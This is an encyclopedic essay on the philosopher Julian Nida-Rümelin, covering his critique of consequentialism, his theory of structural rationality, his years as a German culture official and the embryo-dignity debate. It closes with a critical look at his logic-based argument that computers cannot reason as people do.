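# Julian Nida-Rümelin: philosopher of practical reason, German culture minister and AI ethicist

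## Studies, first professorships and the theory of practical reason, 1975–1998

Julian Nida-Rümelin, born in Munich in 1954, is a German philosopher who has worked on rationality, ethics and political theory. He became known among academics for his critique of consequentialism, the view that an act is right, or rational, only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. From 1998 he ran cultural policy for the city of Munich, and in 2001 and 2002 he was Minister of State for Culture, the federal government's commissioner for culture and media, under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. He then returned to academia, held chairs at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) and presided over the German Society for Philosophy. Since 2018 he has argued for digital humanism, the position that digital technology should extend people's capacity to act responsibly and that machines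 are tools, not persons. From 2020 to 2024 he was vice-chair of the German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises the government and parliament.

### From Munich to Göttingen

Nida-Rümelin studied physics and philosophy, along with mathematics, political science and logic, in Munich and Tübingen between 1975 and 1980. He took both his higher degrees at LMU Munich under the philosopher of science Wolfgang Stegmüller. After the war, Stegmüller had done much to re-establish analytic philosophy, a tradition that relies on logic and close argument, at German-speaking universities.

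Sources differ on the date of Nida-Rümelin's doctorate. His own *Curriculum Vitae* and the German Ethics Council's biography of him give 1984. The profile *Prof. Dr. Julian Nida-Rümelin* from BayFOR, the Bavarian Research Alliance, gives 1983, and his list of publications, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2025), dates the thesis to the same year. Nida-Rümelin (2005) wrote in the reissue of *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik* ("Decision Theory and Ethics") that he had completed the text in 1982. He probably finished writing in 1982, submitted the thesis in 1983 and received the degree in 1984.

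He stayed at LMU as an assistant until 1989, when he completed his habilitation, the postdoctoral qualification traditionally required for a German professorship. In 1991 he held a visiting post in the United States, probably at the University of Minnesota in Minneapolis, where BayFOR places it. The author biography for one of his later books has "state university of Minnesota", which fits the same institution but may have led some accounts to name Minnesota State University, a different one.

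From 1991 to 1993 he held the chair of ethics in the life sciences at Tübingen and sat on the board of the university's interdisciplinary centre for ethics in the sciences. In 1993 he moved to Göttingen to succeed Günther Patzig, a scholar of Aristotle's logic who also wrote on ethics. Sources again disagree on the dates. Nida-Rümelin and the German Ethics Council say he held the chair until 2003, while BayFOR says he held it until 1998 and returned as an honorary professor from 2001 to 2003. He left for Munich's city government in 1998, so Göttingen was his main occupation only until then. The later end date would make sense if he kept the chair while on leave, but that is hard to reconcile with an honorary professorship at the same university.

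While at Göttingen, Nida-Rümelin was president of the Society for Analytic Philosophy from 1994 to 1997. From 1995 to 1997 he also ran a project on structural rationality, funded by the German Research Foundation, and in 1996 he gave a lecture tour on the idea at American philosophy departments.

### A consequentialist changes his mind

Nida-Rümelin, later a critic of consequentialism, recalled in *Structural rationality in game theory* (1998) that he "soon became a consequentialist", and described this as the natural result of questioning inherited rules. In his account, a critical person wants to know where a duty comes from, and if nobody can say, one way to remain rational is to choose acts as means to good effects.

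In "Ökonomische Rationalität und praktische Vernunft" ("Economic Rationality and Practical Reason"), his chapter in *Moralische Entscheidung und rationale Wahl*, edited by Hollis and Vossenkuhl (1992), Nida-Rümelin described how a problem about cooperation changed his mind about consequentialism. For a long time he had thought that a consequentialist could accommodate every standard objection. If people care about others as well as themselves, the consequentialist could include that concern in the measure of value. If they know too little, the consequentialist could adjust for what they know. The coordination of many people's separate decisions was the first problem he could not accommodate.

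His doctoral thesis, *Rationalität und Moralität*, dealt with the relation between rationality and morality and with the use of decision theory in ethics. He published it almost unchanged in 1987 as *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*. His habilitation thesis, some 500 pages long, became the much shorter *Kritik des Konsequentialismus* ("Critique of Consequentialism", 1993). According to the publisher's text for the second edition (1995), the book's central claim is that the view that a reasonable person does whatever has the best consequences is false, although it seems trivially true.

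Critics of utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, usually object that it sometimes requires people to do terrible things. Nida-Rümelin thinks this objection is sound but too narrow. In "Why Consequentialism Fails", a 1997 paper reprinted in the 2005 volume, he observed that consequentialism in ethics is persuasive because of a consequentialist theory of rational action in general. Anyone who accepts the general theory will find the ethical one natural, so he argued against the general theory. Moral action, he argued, is one kind of rational action, and an act with the best reasons in its favour cannot be irrational. Some moral acts do not count as rational by consequentialist standards, so he concluded that those standards must be wrong.

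A defender can reject the second step, and many do, by saying that morality and rationality are separate standards which sometimes conflict. Nida-Rümelin rejected this view in *Rationality and morality* (1994), writing that "There can be only one normative theory". Elsewhere he objects that "you should do x, but it is irrational to do x" makes a poor moral imperative. This is a fair point about how people talk, but it does not quite show that the two standards never conflict, and much of his argument rests on the premise that they don't.

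Nida-Rümelin's positive account begins with ordinary reasons. In "Die Vielfalt guter Gründe" ("The Plurality of Good Reasons"), an article in the journal issue that Preyer (1994) edited as *Rationalität I*, he gives the example of a dinner guest who passes the salt because his neighbour asked for it. The guest does not first estimate the effects, and he has a reason to pass it even if he believes that food with less salt is healthier. Promises and official duties give reasons in much the same way. An official should refuse a bribe even if it would leave both parties better off, and merely weighing up the effects may already breach the duties of the post. Nida-Rümelin concedes that the salt example alone does not refute consequentialism, but he places the burden of proof on anyone who reduces all good reasons to one principle. They would have to reconstruct each of these cases from that principle,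 and he sees neither how to do that nor why one should want to.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Nida-Rümelin's theory of practical reason, the capacity to decide what to do by weighing reasons, came out of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

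| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 / 3 | 0 / 5 |
| **A defects** | 5 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A either way, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy and cooperation the dominated one. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has one of 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + p, which is never less than 1 and grows as A's trust in B grows. The same reasoning applies to B, so two people who each maximise their own payoff get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

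Nida-Rümelin used the original story, with prison terms for payoffs, and kept to a single round to keep the argument transparent. (Over many rounds, fear of retaliation can make cooperation advantageous.) In the chapter in Hollis and Vossenkuhl he first defined collective irrationality. A combination of acts is collectively irrational if another combination would be better for the group. He assumed only that a combination is better for the group if someone gains and no one loses. Mutual defection is therefore collectively irrational, because both players would gain by moving to 3/3.

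He then argued that practical reason requires an individual act to fit into a structure of collective behaviour that a rational person can accept. A practice in which everyone may defect leads to 1/1 and is not acceptable. A practice of cooperation leads to 3/3, and A has a reason to play A's part in it. The fact that the act fits the better structure is a sufficient motive, so A need not become kinder or stop preferring 5 to 3.

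This is structural rationality, the view that an act is rational if it fits a pattern of action the agent has reason to want, even where another act would do better taken alone. The outcome 5/0 is also efficient, since any change from it would leave the winner worse off, so efficiency alone would allow a practice in which A always exploits B. The requirement that a rational person could accept the structure has to rule that out. Nida-Rümelin pointed to a contract argument, based on what people could agree to, but did not develop it in that chapter. He also said that a full theory would have to include rights and virtues, and the example of the official who refuses a mutually profitable bribe shows why.

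Changing what people want might rescue maximisation. The economist Amartya Sen had proposed ranking preferences morally by whether people who acted on them would end up cooperating. Nida-Rümelin tested this by going through all 24 ways in which both players could rank the four outcomes symmetrically. Six of them make cooperation dominant, including consistent altruism but also self-hatred, in which each player puts the outcome that is worst for himself at the top. A strong sense of justice is not among the six, because it makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. He concluded that ranking preferences by their results does not reflect their moral merit, and that telling people to act as if they had other preferences is needlessly indirect, since one can simply tell them to do their part.

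Nida-Rümelin's model case is cooperation, but he finds the same structure within a single person's life. In *Einführung und Überblick*, the introduction to his 2020 book on practical reason, he describes people whose wishes change from one moment to the next. Someone who always acted on the wish of the moment would become a series of different agents. A reasonable person chooses individual acts with a longer-term pattern in mind, and the pattern usually leaves some room for choice. Someone who wants to play the cello well has a reason to practise tonight, even if something else would be a better use of the evening considered alone.

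### What the utility theorem commits a person to

Nida-Rümelin thinks the strongest case for consequentialism comes from mathematics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few modest conditions behaves as if maximising a numerical quantity. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result, and Nida-Rümelin calls preferences that meet the conditions "Ramsey-coherent".

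Some of the conditions concern plain outcomes. A person can compare any two of them (completeness), and if she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers a to c (transitivity). There is also a formality, reflexivity: every outcome is at least as good as itself. These conditions give only a ranking. To get numbers, she must rank lotteries over the outcomes as well, subject to four further conditions:

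- she is indifferent between lotteries that the rules of probability make equivalent (reduction);
- she can swap a lottery for an outcome she finds equally good, in any context, without a change in her preferences (substitution);
- of two lotteries between the same two outcomes, she prefers the one with the higher chance of the better outcome (monotonicity);
- for every outcome x there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between x and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise (continuity).

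If her preferences meet all of these, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome xᵢ, such that she finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of xᵢ under L and M. In short, one can represent her as maximising expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Continuity is where the numbers come from. Give the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0, and the value of x is the p at which she is indifferent. On that scale the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. A player with these utilities is indifferent between a certain 3 and a lottery with a 60% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 0.

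Consequentialists argue that anyone who accepts the conditions must accept maximisation, and that maximisation is consequentialism. Nida-Rümelin accepts the first claim but rejects the second. In Hollis and Vossenkuhl's volume, he pointed out that none of the conditions concerns why a person prefers what she prefers. Someone who always obeys Kant's moral law could satisfy all of them. She would then be maximising a function, but that would not be her motive. The conditions are rules of coherence, and the function represents coherent preferences, whatever their source.

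He illustrated this with a case of theft in the paper "Why Rational Deontological Action Optimizes Subjective Value", also in his 2005 volume. (A deontological rule is one that binds whether or not following it has the best results.) A person can choose among three acts, each of which is certain to lead to a different state of the world. She likes the first state best and the third least, but the act that leads to the first is stealing. She therefore prefers the second act to the first, although she prefers the first state to the second. Both rankings are complete and transitive, so her preferences are coherent. Standard decision theory cannot represent them because it identifies each act with the prospect of its consequences, which Nida-Rümelin considers a fault in the theory.

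The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. If A cooperates and is coherent, the function that represents A's choices ranks cooperating above defecting, so it cannot be the function in the table, which records A's interests. Many economists will answer that A was then never in a prisoner's dilemma, because they hold that choices reveal preferences and that the payoffs should already include everything that motivates A. This dispute is partly about words, but it is also about whether the number A maximises explains the choice or only summarises it. Nida-Rümelin seems to be right that it only summarises the choice, because the proof of the theorem does not depend on any motive. He has shown that one can accept decision theory without being a consequentialist, but showing that one should requires his other arguments, about promises and cooperation.

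### Two objections

Structural rationality resembles rule consequentialism, and a sceptical reader may suspect that the two are the same. Rule consequentialists judge sets of rules by the effects of their general adoption, and then judge acts by the rules. Similarly, A cooperates because a general practice of cooperation turns out better for everyone, and Nida-Rümelin's chapter in Hollis and Vossenkuhl places optimising consequences, in a structural sense and not act by act, at the centre of an adequate theory. In 2004 Bernward Gesang asked in the *Zeitschrift für philosophische Forschung* whether utilitarianism can itself be structurally rational and protect personal projects. Nida-Rümelin replied in the same issue with *Utilitarismus und strukturelle Rationalität* (2004).

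His best answer concerns the source of reasons. A rule consequentialist holds that a promise binds because a rule of keeping promises has good effects, whereas Nida-Rümelin treats the promise itself as the reason. Evidence that a habit of honouring requests or promises has good effects may strengthen that conviction but does not replace it. Rule consequentialists also have to explain why someone who cares only about good effects should keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. Nida-Rümelin avoids this old difficulty because nobody in his theory has that single aim. Paul Guyer, a philosopher at Brown University, brings out the contrast in his endorsement of *A Theory of Practical Reason* (2023), the English version of the 2020 book. He writes that what counts as a good reason depends on how it fits with a person's beliefs and preferences as a whole, and with those of the groups the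 person deals with.

This answer is convincing for promises and offices but weaker for the prisoner's dilemma. There, the cooperative practice has little to recommend it except its results, and a rule consequentialist would reach the same verdict by nearly the same reasoning. This is awkward for Nida-Rümelin because the prisoner's dilemma is his model case, yet it is where his theory is hardest to distinguish from its rival.

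The other, more practical objection is that A risks being left with 0 if B defects. Nida-Rümelin's short definition in *Cooperation* (2019) does not help, since it defines a cooperative act simply as the choice of the dominated strategy in a situation like the prisoner's dilemma. By that definition, a person who chooses this strategy knowing that the other will defect is still cooperating. The fuller account in *Einführung und Überblick* does better. There, a person who genuinely cooperates acts in the expectation of a joint action, made up of everyone's contributions, that is better for all than what would follow if each pursued only their own interest. If A expects B to defect, there is no joint action to contribute to, and A has no structural reason to cooperate.

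An orthodox game theorist will not accept this, because defection leads by 1 + p, so the more A expects B to cooperate, the more a maximiser in A's position gains by defecting. Nida-Rümelin accepts this calculation. His abstract for the talk *Cooperation and (structural) Rationality* (2013) says that on the usual theory rational agents should not cooperate in a single round, "but they do, it seems", and he blames the theory. The two sides disagree about whether "this is my part in what we are doing" can be a reason in its own right. If it can, the reply succeeds whenever A has good grounds to expect cooperation.

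Whether to cooperate remains open when the probability that B will cooperate is neither high nor low. With the payoffs above, a cooperator does at least as well on average as under mutual defection if B is at least one-third likely to cooperate (3p ≥ 1). One could treat that threshold as a minimum, but it is not Nida-Rümelin's rule. He never set out to supply criteria for particular decisions, and he thinks it is misleading to picture ethics as a recipe book.

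### Applied ethics and the approach to politics

Despite that distrust of recipes, he also worked on practical questions. While at Tübingen he wrote an expert opinion on the ethical and decision-theoretic aspects of energy from biomass for the academy of technology assessment in Stuttgart. In 1996 he edited *Angewandte Ethik* ("Applied Ethics"), an 883-page handbook on the ethics of separate fields. The *Schriftenverzeichnis* lists seven chapters that he wrote or co-wrote, including ones on animals, science, political institutions and the ethics of risk ("Ethik des Risikos"). Risk was an obvious subject for him, because maximising expected utility is the standard method for decisions about risk, and his critique of consequentialism is aimed at exactly that use of it.

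Digital technology was only a minor topic in his work in these years. In May 1995 he debated the media theorist Norbert Bolz under the title "New Media – End of Philosophy?" at an event hosted by the Social Democrats' cultural forum. His ties to the party were growing closer. In November 1996 he wrote a working paper on the philosophy of social democracy, with "cooperation" in its title, for a commission of the party's executive. That year he also published an article on integration as a guiding idea for cultural policy. In July 1998 he became head of Munich's culture department.

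## Culture offices in Munich and Berlin, 1998–2002

Nida-Rümelin had no career in arts administration before Munich appointed him, but he had been writing about culture for some years. In 1994 he published an article in a Bavarian artists' magazine on exhibition fees, the payments artists seek for showing their work. The Social Democratic Party (SPD) knew him mainly as a philosopher. In June 1997 he took part in a forum on justice at a congress of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the party. That year he and Wolfgang Thierse, one of the party's deputy leaders, started the book series *Philosophie und Politik*.

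The five volumes, published between 1997 and 2001, included contributions from both academics and politicians. The American political theorist Michael Walzer and Oskar Lafontaine, then leader of the SPD, both wrote for the first. Amartya Sen, whose ranking of preferences Nida-Rümelin had criticised in his work on the prisoner's dilemma, contributed to the second. In a 1998 volume, Gerhard Schröder, who became chancellor that year, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas discussed Habermas's book on "the inclusion of the other". Michael Naumann, the first Minister of State for Culture, wrote for the last two. Schröder already knew Nida-Rümelin when he needed a successor to Naumann in 2000.

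### Munich and the Kammerspiele

By then he had spent more than two years as Munich's head of culture under Christian Ude, the city's Social Democratic mayor. Much of the work was routine. Landeshauptstadt München's *Kulturausschuss* (2000) gives the agenda for a committee meeting on 7 December 2000, which included his report on the year's work in the city's science programme. The agenda also included grants for computers and network links at the adult education centre, and a higher operating subsidy from 2002 to 2004.

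His most disputed decision concerned the Kammerspiele, Munich's city-owned theatre. Dieter Dorn had worked there since the 1970s and had run it since 1983. *Tratschender Prospero* (Leibold, 2013), a review of Dorn's memoirs, attributes his departure in 2001 to Nida-Rümelin's wish for a new start. The state of Bavaria hired Dorn to run its own theatre in Munich, the Residenztheater, and Frank Baumbauer came from the Schauspielhaus in Hamburg to take over the Kammerspiele.

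Slovaronline's entry *Baumbauer, Frank* reports "extensive controversy" and says that city officials dismissed Dorn in 2001. That is probably the year the change took effect, since Nida-Rümelin had left Munich by then. The entry also suggests that Baumbauer was not a reckless choice, because his Hamburg theatre, the largest playhouse in Germany with 1,397 seats, had some of the country's best attendance rates.

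Baumbauer had a harder time in Munich. The theatre magazine *Die Deutsche Bühne* reported in 2009 that many subscribers followed Dorn. They were used to productions built around the text and to actors they had known for years, whereas Baumbauer brought in unfamiliar actors and directors who took great liberties with plays. His *Othello* infuriated some of the audience and thrilled others. According to the magazine, resistance was strongest at the beginning, so the decision looks better over a decade than it did in the first seasons. Munich ended up with two large theatres in very different styles, but only because Bavaria was willing to pay for Dorn's.

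### Embryos and human dignity

Naumann resigned on 22 November 2000 to return to journalism at the weekly *Die Zeit*. *Germany's first federal minister of culture since World War II resigns* (Sorbello, 2001) quoted the *Berliner Zeitung*, which called his successor, Nida-Rümelin, "a consensus politician" who wanted to unite elite and popular culture. Nida-Rümelin was in a bitter public dispute before he took office. On 31 December he published an article in *Der Tagesspiegel* asking whether anything counted against human cloning. On 3 January 2001, a week before his term began, the same paper printed his "Wo die Menschenwürde beginnt" ("Where Human Dignity Begins").

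The British House of Commons had voted in December to allow research on cloned human embryos for the treatment of serious disease. German law was much stricter. As *Embryonenschutz und Menschenwürde-Argument* explains, the Embryo Protection Act counts a fertilised egg as an embryo from the moment the cell nuclei fuse, and anyone who kills embryos in Germany to obtain stem cells commits a crime. The first article of the constitution also declares human dignity inviolable, which German lawyers generally take to mean that nobody may trade it off against other goods. On this reading, if an early embryo has dignity, the promise of new treatments cannot justify violating it.

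Nida-Rümelin argued that it does not. His reasoning had four steps:

1. To violate someone's dignity is to degrade them, by taking away their self-respect.
2. Respect for dignity is therefore called for only where a being can suffer such a loss.
3. An embryo has no self-respect for anyone to damage.
4. The criterion of human dignity therefore does not extend to embryos.

He favoured graded protection for embryos, which would leave room for research with therapeutic aims without letting researchers do whatever they like. This fits his earlier work on animals, including a 1997 lecture titled "Warum nicht nur Menschen moralisch zählen" ("Why Not Only Humans Count Morally"). On that view, a being can have moral claims without human dignity.

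His argument about embryos also fits his critique of consequentialism. A consequentialist could have argued that the cures outweigh the harm to the embryo. Nida-Rümelin accepted that dignity must not be weighed against other goods, but he denied that dignity was at stake, so the benefits and harms could be weighed. His idea of dignity is close to that of the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, who holds that the institutions of a decent society do not humiliate people, and who explains humiliation as an injury to self-respect. Margalit wrote for the last volume of *Philosophie und Politik*, published in 2001 as *Für eine Politik der Würde* ("For a Politics of Dignity").

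The philosopher Robert Spaemann, a Catholic who had taught at LMU, took the opposite position in the same debate. He held that anything begotten by human beings that develops by itself towards adult human form is "someone" at every stage, never "something". He therefore thought nobody may use it for spare parts, however much others are suffering. In his view, dignity comes with being human and does not depend on any ability, which rules out the second step.

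The theologian Eberhard Schockenhoff attacked the argument's separation of dignity from life in a 2001 essay for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats. The Prussian legal code of 1794 had granted the rights of humanity to unborn children from conception, and Schockenhoff credited Kant with justifying this philosophically. On this reading, human dignity cannot be separated from an inalienable right to life. But if violating dignity means humiliating someone, killing is a separate wrong, since a being can be killed painlessly without being humiliated. The distinction matters because German law allows more exceptions to the right to life than to dignity. Citing Kant does not settle the question, because he based dignity on the capacity for moral self-government, which an embryo has at most as a potential.

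Nida-Rümelin also met opposition within the government he had joined, including from Justice Minister Herta Däubler-Gmelin. Her interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in May 2001 was titled *Die Würde des Embryos ist unbezweifelbar* ("The Dignity of the Embryo Is Beyond Doubt"; Däubler-Gmelin and Bahners 2001). The law partly supported her. In a 1975 judgment on abortion, the Federal Constitutional Court had rejected something like Nida-Rümelin's criterion, holding that human life has dignity whether or not its bearer is aware of it. But the court spoke of life from the fourteenth day after conception at the latest, and researchers take stem cells from embryos about five days old, so it had not ruled on the embryos he had in mind.

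Newborn babies are a bigger problem for him. They have no self-respect to lose either, yet few people would say they lack dignity. If Nida-Rümelin counts the self-respect they will later have, he has to explain why the future self-respect of embryos does not count. If he does not count it, he has to protect babies on some other ground, and dignity then covers much less than most Germans think. He could point out that babies feel pain and already live among people who treat them as persons, but neither fact has much to do with self-respect.

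He answered his critics in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* on 3 February under the title "Humanismus ist nicht teilbar" ("Humanism Is Indivisible"). The title asserts the principle that critics such as Spaemann thought he had given up. His criterion protects everyone who can be humiliated, however weak or dependent, so it need not divide adults into classes, but it provides less basis for protecting babies.

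Still, a narrow definition of human dignity has advantages. In *Instrumentalisierung und Menschenwürde*, Dieter Birnbacher, a utilitarian philosopher who had debated consequentialism with Nida-Rümelin in 1997, discussed the suspicion that "human dignity" is an empty formula into which people read whatever they already believe. Nida-Rümelin's definition avoids that objection, though it is open to many others. It also made central the question of which capacities a being needs for dignity, and he later asked the same question about machines.

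Parliament did not follow him, and in January 2002 it chose a compromise. Research was allowed, under conditions, on imported stem cell lines created before that year, while the ban on destroying embryos in Germany remained. The argument returned in 2003, when Däubler-Gmelin's successor, Brigitte Zypries, questioned the status of embryos outside the womb. Deutsche Welle reported criticism from the Catholic bishops and the Christian Democrats. A leading Green insisted that the law needed no change.

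### What the minister could do

Nida-Rümelin took office as federal culture commissioner on 10 January 2001. Schröder had created the post in 1998 to combine tasks previously spread across several ministries. The commissioner belongs to the Chancellery and has no vote in the cabinet. States and cities are responsible for schools, universities and most theatres and museums. The commissioner can draft or influence national laws that affect culture, fund institutions of national importance, support film and look after memorials to the victims of the Nazi and East German dictatorships.

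In other fields, such as education, which the states control, the minister can do little more than speak. In March 2002 Nida-Rümelin opened a congress of educational researchers in Munich with the lecture *Zur kulturellen Dimension der Bildung* ("On the Cultural Dimension of Education"). Even some federal cultural work lay outside his office. Cineuropa's *New Minister for Culture* reported that his successor, Christina Weiss, wanted to take over the Goethe-Institut, which promotes German culture abroad, from the Foreign Ministry.

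Berlin was the main exception, because the capital could not pay for all its museums and opera houses. According to The Art Newspaper, a deal made under Naumann gave the city 100 million marks a year on condition that prestigious institutions came under national control. Naumann and Christoph Stölzl, Berlin's culture minister, disagreed over which ones. Naumann wanted the Philharmonic and the Jewish Museum, while Stölzl thought the federation should take on places that were national by history and character, such as the State Opera. Nida-Rümelin completed what Naumann had begun with the Jewish Museum, which became a federal foundation in 2001, during his term.

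Nida-Rümelin also inherited a larger project, the Holocaust memorial in Berlin. Naumann had persuaded its architect, Peter Eisenman, to change the design, as Sorbello noted, and parliament had voted for the memorial in 1999. Construction began in 2003, and the memorial opened in 2005. Nida-Rümelin was responsible for it in the years between the vote and construction, after the main decisions had been made. Thierse, his co-editor, had a more visible role as chair of the memorial foundation's board.

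Nida-Rümelin can claim the most credit for the Federal Cultural Foundation, which the government established in Halle in March 2002. Chancellor Willy Brandt had called for a national arts foundation in 1973, but the states had long been wary of one. The government set the foundation up under private law, so it did not need the states' consent. The foundation supports projects of national or international scope, but not the permanent running of theatres and museums.

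Two laws took effect in the last weeks of Nida-Rümelin's term. From September 2002, anyone who met the legal conditions had a right to official recognition of a new foundation. The Justice Ministry led that reform, and a tax law to encourage donors had already passed in 2000, under Naumann. From October, the law on book prices required every bookseller to charge the price set by the publisher. The trade had long done this by contract, but the European Commission had challenged the contracts under competition law. Both laws completed efforts that began before his term, and he shares the credit with other ministries and parliament.

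### Cultural policy as a framework

Nida-Rümelin's 2018 essay "Die Kulturpolitik des Bundes als Ordnungspolitik" describes federal cultural policy as *Ordnungspolitik*, a German economists' term for policy that sets the rules of a market and leaves the results to the people who trade in it. Applied to culture, this means that the federal government does not compete with the states, which run and pay for institutions. Its task is to make sure that laws on tax, foundations or competition leave room for the arts.

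The book price law is a good example. Without it, large retailers can sell bestsellers cheaply and draw customers away from small shops, which then find it harder to stock less popular books. The law does not tell anyone what to publish or read. The case also resembles the prisoner's dilemma, with undercutting as defection. But a price agreement among sellers is a cartel, and buyers pay higher prices because of it. Cooperation among booksellers benefits the public only if readers value the variety of shops and titles more than the discounts they give up.

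The Federal Cultural Foundation fits the idea less well, because it chooses and funds particular projects. Nida-Rümelin's essays from his time in office suggest that he wanted more than neutral rules. One of his 2001 titles calls for a "gestaltende Kulturpolitik", a cultural policy that actively shapes things, and another returns to integration, the theme of his 1996 article. He also wrote in 2001 on high culture, subculture and popular culture, the division that the *Berliner Zeitung* expected him to bridge. The 2018 formula describes the laws of 2002 better than his whole programme. It does not describe his time in Munich at all, because there he had replaced the head of a theatre to change what happened on its stage.

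His term ended on 22 October 2002, even though Schröder's coalition had narrowly won the September election. Cineuropa reported that he had stepped down, but its report gave no reason. He probably wanted to return to philosophy, since he had kept up his university ties throughout. Göttingen had made him an honorary professor two days into his term. According to *Nida-Rümelin heute zum Honorarprofessor ernannt* (Fuhrmann-Koch, 2001), the university's president said it wanted to stay in touch with him. Humboldt University in Berlin also made him an honorary professor in 2002.

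## Return to Munich and the first work on machines, 2003–2017

By Nida-Rümelin's own account, he moved to LMU Munich in 2004 as professor of political theory and philosophy at the Geschwister-Scholl-Institut, the university's institute of political science, which he directed until 2007. In 2009 he took a chair of philosophy and political theory in the philosophy faculty, where he was dean until 2012. He was also president of the German Society for Philosophy from 2009 to 2011. The society's congress met in Munich in 2011, and he edited the proceedings with Elif Özmen under the title *Welt der Gründe* ("World of Reasons").

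During these years Nida-Rümelin often criticised the Bologna process, the European reform that replaced Germany's long degree courses with bachelor's and master's degrees. In 2005 he described the university as on the wrong track "between Humboldt and McKinsey", the founder of the German research university and a management consultancy.

### Reasons and freedom

Three short books he wrote for the publisher Reclam are also about reasons: *Strukturelle Rationalität* (2001), *Über menschliche Freiheit* ("On Human Freedom", 2005) and *Verantwortung* ("Responsibility", 2011). He treats rationality, freedom and responsibility as aspects of one capacity. In his view, a person is free and responsible to the extent that reasons move them. *Philosophy as Theory of Reason* (Nida-Rümelin, 2022) later defined reason as the capacity to deliberate together with a willingness to be influenced by the result.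 Suppose a doctor considers whether to tell a patient about a mistake. If she would have kept quiet whatever she concluded, her deliberation had no effect on what she did, and to that extent she was not free. If she acted on her conclusion and would have acted differently had she concluded otherwise, one can ask for her reasons and hold her to them.

The book on freedom followed a public dispute about neuroscience. In April 2004 the *Frankfurter Rundschau* printed a debate between Nida-Rümelin and the brain researcher Wolf Singer, who held that the brain's wiring determines what people decide and that free will is an illusion. Nida-Rümelin came to describe freedom as the "naturalistic underdetermination" of reasons, meaning that nothing natural science can describe determines in advance which reasons will persuade a person.

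Many philosophers think this asks for too much. The doctor's brain could determine her decision through her deliberation, and the deliberation would still make a difference, because she would have acted differently if she had reasoned differently. To rule this out, Nida-Rümelin needed to show that a brain could not carry out deliberation mechanically, and he looked to logic for an argument.

### Is reasoning an algorithm?

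In *Reasons against naturalizing epistemic reasons*, which his own list dates to 2009, Nida-Rümelin (2010) gave three arguments against naturalism, here the view that natural science can fully describe and explain reasons, freedom and responsibility. First, he argued that epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something, are normative. If a wet street is a reason to believe that it has rained, then someone who sees it ought to believe so, and a description of a brain does not include an "ought". Second, he argued that epistemic reasons are objective. The wet street is a reason whether or not anyone has noticed it, so the reason cannot be a state of somebody's mind. Third, he argued that at least some epistemic reasons are non-computable, because no algorithm (a fixed step-by-step procedure of the kind a computer carries out) can represent them.

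Nida-Rümelin also held that one can turn every reason into an epistemic one. A reason to keep a promise, for example, is a reason to believe that one ought to keep it. The three arguments would therefore apply to practical reason as well.

The argument from non-computability draws on theorems that Kurt Gödel and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s. Nida-Rümelin returned to it in a later essay, *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022), in *Digital Humanism*, the English edition of their 2018 book, gave a version for general readers. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

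1. No algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is valid, that is, true however one interprets its terms.
2. People nevertheless prove theorems in logic and mathematics and understand why they are true.
3. Their reasoning therefore does not follow an algorithm.
4. Natural science can fully explain only processes that run like algorithms, and digital computers run nothing else.
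5. Natural science therefore cannot fully explain reasoning, and no computer can reason as people do.

Church proved the first premise in 1936, but it is weaker than it looks. It rules out a procedure that always stops with the right answer about whether a formula of first-order logic is valid, but not one that finds a proof of every valid formula. Gödel had shown in 1929 that every valid formula has a proof, so a computer that lists all possible proofs in order of length will eventually reach one. For example, it will find a proof of "if there is someone whom everybody admires, then everybody admires somebody", which is valid. The converse, "if everybody admires somebody, then there is someone whom everybody admires", is invalid because it is false of two people who each admire only themselves, and the computer will look for a proof of it for ever. One could program it to look for counterexamples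 too, but some invalid formulas have only infinite ones.

Nida-Rümelin therefore overstates the result when he writes in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* that first-order logic does not allow for "algorithmic proof writing". In a footnote, he and Weidenfeld go further and suggest that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, produces the sequence of sentences that makes up such a proof. But such a machine exists for every finished proof, since for any finite sequence there is a machine that prints it. Nida-Rümelin also traces the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which concerns stronger systems that include arithmetic. If such a system is consistent and a machine can list its axioms, there is some arithmetical statement it can neither prove nor refute, though a system with one more axiom can prove it.

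The second premise is true, but the third step does not follow. People have no general procedure for deciding validity either. Logicians prove some formulas, refute others and fail to settle the rest, and a computer with a good but limited algorithm would do the same. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are right that "non-computable" does not mean "unjustifiable", and mathematicians seldom follow a procedure they could write down. But mathematicians might still follow an algorithm without knowing it, just as speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state.

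To close this gap, Nida-Rümelin cites the philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that people can outdo any given machine. For every consistent machine that proves truths of arithmetic, he said, there is a sentence that the machine cannot prove but a person can see to be true. But the person knows the sentence is true only if they know the machine is consistent, and with a complicated machine they usually do not. They can prove that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, but the machine can prove that too. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems can never be solved by the human mind.

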